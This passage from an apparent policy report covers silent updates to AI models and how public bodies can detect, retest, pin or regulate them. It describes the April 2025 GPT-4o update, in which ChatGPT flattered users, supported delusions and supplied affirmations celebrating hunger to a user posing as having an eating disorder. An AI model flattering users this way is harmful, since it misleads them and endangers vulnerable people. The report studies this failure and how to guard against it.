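On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a new version under the same name, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated being hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of the model supporting delusions.

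According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had been in general use for three or four days.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score best on several measures. The April update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes approve a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

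OpenAI had also tested the combined model before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the release process had no test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the experts' concerns and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

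Few public bodies could match that testing, and it missed the fault because nobody had written a test for it. An institution that retested GPT-4o for violent content or factual errors would probably have missed it too. The expert testers came closest to catching it, which is a reason to have a few experienced teachers or caseworkers use a new version freely for an hour, in addition to testing it with any fixed set of questions.

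OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. It has since made voluntary commitments to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, and to tell users about updates even when they seem small.

### An earlier argument about GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the first well-known study of this problem. They asked both versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The average response shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version ignored the instruction and answered only yes or no. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, improved from 50% to 76% over the same period.

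In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in the model's behavior, not its abilities. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat, while cheaper later training shapes how it responds. The study's first version had tested the models only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that neither model was really checking. The March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "not prime".

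Chen and colleagues' 84% comes from a revised version of the study, which also includes 500 numbers that are not prime. The March model still did much better in that version, perhaps because the two teams chose different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor removed any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all the non-primes in their range, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to spot. James Zou, who worked on the study with Chen, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether such a model is getting better or worse.

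The critics were probably right about ability, but this doesn't help a buyer much. An approved list that covers model behaviour is about the model's habits, and a caseworker whose carefully worded instructions stop working has the same problem whether the model has lost ability or only changed its habits. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that software built on a model can break when the model's behaviour changes. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, thought the lack of release notes might be the most important issue.

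### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers have since built tests that outsiders can run on an endpoint, the address that gives other software paid access to a company's model. Many school and office products send their users' questions to an endpoint.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with true copies, which anyone can run because Meta publishes the weights. The researchers sent the same prompts to both, collected about ten answers to each prompt, and tested whether answers from the two sources differed more from each other than answers from the same source did. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed the test. Some endpoints' answers were further from the true model's than a different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than $1.

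Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to endpoints and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. Across 189 endpoints from ten providers, they found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, while Microsoft's Azure, which many public bodies use, had two across four endpoints. Nearly all the suspected changes were in models with published weights, which buyers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers could not confirm the changes, since two of the providers they asked about earlier changes would not share details and two others didn't reply. Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace supply the probabilities it needs.

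A newer method detects changes using only the model's text output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for short prompts after which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two words. A tiny change to the model shifts its output towards one of them. Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 endpoints they monitored changed and stayed changed, including the redirected Mistral model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year.

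*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by asking them for a random number, colour or city. Their answers are not truly random, and the patterns differ between models. One Qwen model, asked for a number from 1 to 100, answered 42 every time. Of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, ten gave answers that differed as much as those of two different models commonly do. One company's flagship, marketed as its own model, was indistinguishable from a freely available Qwen model. Bruckner stresses that such results can have innocent causes, such as updated weights or approved compression. Even so, a public body with rules about its suppliers would want to know whose model it was using.

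The most recent test, *API-TAIL* (October 2026), looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest providers also vary their settings and default instructions without documenting them. The method measures how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model, adjusts for shifts that affect every answer, and counts the answers that are still unusual. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, it detected substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But in one trial, where the substitute was the same company's previous release, it never detected the switch. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Claude or ChatGPT.

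Unofficial resellers do much worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 24 endpoints from three such services failed a check of the model's identity. The audit did not cover official cloud channels. Public bodies rarely buy from unofficial resellers, but a very cheap app might depend on one.

None of these tests can show whether a change made a model safer or more dangerous. But they are cheap enough to run every day, and an institution can use the results to decide when to pay for a proper test.

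### How long a review stays current

Suppose a company updates its model every six weeks and an institution reviews it once a year, on the day a new version comes out. The reviewed version is then in use for 6 of the 52 weeks, or about 12% of the time. With a quarterly review, it is in use for 6 of every 13 weeks, or about 46%. The rest of the time, staff and pupils use versions the institution has never checked.

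Those figures are the best cases for that schedule. If the review fell at a random point in a version's life, the version would be replaced three weeks later on average, and the figures would halve to about 6% and 23%.

Some products may go longer than six weeks between changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, which would raise the best cases to 19% and 77%. That count leaves out smaller updates and changes to hidden instructions. The endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues watched changed much less often, about 0.86 times a year each. If changes came at random at that rate, a yearly review would describe the model in use about two-thirds of the time. A yearly review may therefore be tolerable for a product built on a stable endpoint, but it is almost useless for a chatbot that its maker keeps adjusting.

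### What retesting would cost

To test a new version, an institution can send the same set of prompts to the old and new versions and count the harmful answers from each. Suppose that the old version gives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts and that the institution wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% power). The standard formula for the number of prompts per version is

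n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. This gives about 765, and a slightly more exact formula gives 768, so about 770 prompts are enough. The institution would expect about 8 harmful answers from the old version and 23 from the new one.

Sending 770 prompts costs a few dollars at most, so the main expense is staff time to mark the answers. At two minutes per answer, marking one version takes about 26 hours. Nine updates a year would take about 230 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. The institution can keep the old version's marked answers for comparison. A district can't do this for thousands of tools, but a state could test the 20 most popular AI products with fewer than three full-time staff. Software could also sort the answers so that people read only the doubtful ones.

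Smaller changes take far more prompts to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 prompts per version. Detecting a threefold rise in a fault as rare as the earlier example, one dangerous answer in every 10,000 conversations, would take nearly 80,000. This is another reason to aim prompts at known weak spots, such as conversations in which a pupil hints at self-harm.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Half of the 5% would wrongly suggest that the model had improved, leaving a 2.5% chance per update of a false warning that it had got worse. Over nine updates, the chance of at least one is about 20%. An institution should repeat the test with fresh prompts before it acts. It should also compare each version with the one it originally approved, or small declines could add up unnoticed, as they can in a chain of 510(k) clearances.

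To avoid a repeat of the 16 drug codes, the testers would need to keep their prompts secret and replace them regularly.

### Pinning, notice and expiry

Version pinning would keep a buyer on the version it has tested, a protection the Pentagon already had with Claude. Ordinary customers can often request a dated version by name, and OpenAI's endpoints have shown little change, which suggests that a company can keep such a version stable. A contract should state that the hidden instructions and filters stay fixed too, because new instructions can make a pinned model behave like a different product.

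A customer can stay on a pinned version only until the company retires it. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for just a few months, according to AI as Normal Technology, and customers then had to move. A buyer can't usually stop a retirement, but it can ask for a period of, say, 60 days when both the old and new versions are available. That is long enough to run 770 prompts and complain about the results while the old version still works.

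A notice clause requires the vendor to tell the buyer about changes. Most of the clauses in earlier cases cover only changes the vendor considers important, such as "material changes" in the teachers' unions' standard or significant changes in FedRAMP's notification rules. OpenAI thought its April update too subtle to announce, so a clause of that kind would probably not have given buyers the notice they needed. A better clause would require notice of any change, however small, to the model, its instructions, its filters or its supplier. Buyers would get more notices than they could read, but software could collect them and start a test after each one.

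Vendors can't give notice of changes that they don't know about, so buyers have another reason to run their own alarms. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025 faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. Alarms also raise p, because a vendor that skips a notice must expect the buyer to find out.

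Expiry dates remove old certificates from circulation, but with a one-year expiry, staff still use unreviewed versions for 88% of the year. A certificate would work better if it named the version and lapsed when the version changed. Nine full reviews a year would be too many, so a new version could keep the certificate for a short time and lose it if it failed an automatic test. Vendors would then have a reason to run the same kind of test before release. They might also release changes in larger batches, which would make faults harder to trace.

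### The EU rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act will require companies to check that a "high-risk" AI system meets the law's requirements before selling it. This category includes some uses in education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 43 of the Act, a system that has already passed this conformity assessment must go through a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it.

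Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change is substantial if it may affect whether the system complies with the law, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the resulting changes are not substantial as long as the provider decided on them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

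The rule is stronger than most of those in the US cases because it requires a fresh assessment rather than only notice. But the provider is normally the first to judge whether a change "may affect" compliance. A company that replaced the model in software that grades pupils' essays would struggle to argue that compliance could not be affected. A small retraining or a new line in the hidden instructions would leave more room for argument. For education and most other stand-alone uses, Article 43 also lets the provider carry out the new assessment itself. Many general chatbots that pupils use would not count as high-risk.

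These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

### The case against freezing versions

Keeping an approved version of a model also keeps its faults. If a school had pinned the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, its pupils would have kept the flattering model after everyone else got the old one back. A contract that required 30 days' notice of every change would have had a similar effect, because it would have delayed OpenAI's first remedy, a change to the hidden instructions late on a Sunday night. Another month with that model could have been dangerous for a pupil with an eating disorder.

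Updates often make models safer. Chen and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions than the March version, so a customer who stayed on the March version for its better arithmetic would have kept a model more likely to give harmful answers. People also keep finding and sharing new wordings that get past models' safeguards. A company can retrain its current model to resist them, but a customer still using last year's version may stay exposed until it switches to a newer one.

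Keeping a model at its approved version, known as pinning, is easiest to justify where a change in how the model behaves would do the most harm. For example, staff who use software to sort welfare claims have learned which of its answers to distrust, and an update could make that knowledge unreliable. Pinning makes the least sense for an open-ended chatbot used by children, because nobody can predict what they will ask and the maker may need to fix a new fault within hours.

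Contracts can let a vendor make an urgent safety fix at once if it tells the buyer the same day what it changed and why. The buyer could run its 770 prompts afterwards. Ordinary updates would wait until the test was done. Some vendors would be tempted to label every update a safety fix, so the contract should let the buyer return to the previous version if the new one fails the test, unless the previous version has the fault the vendor was trying to fix.
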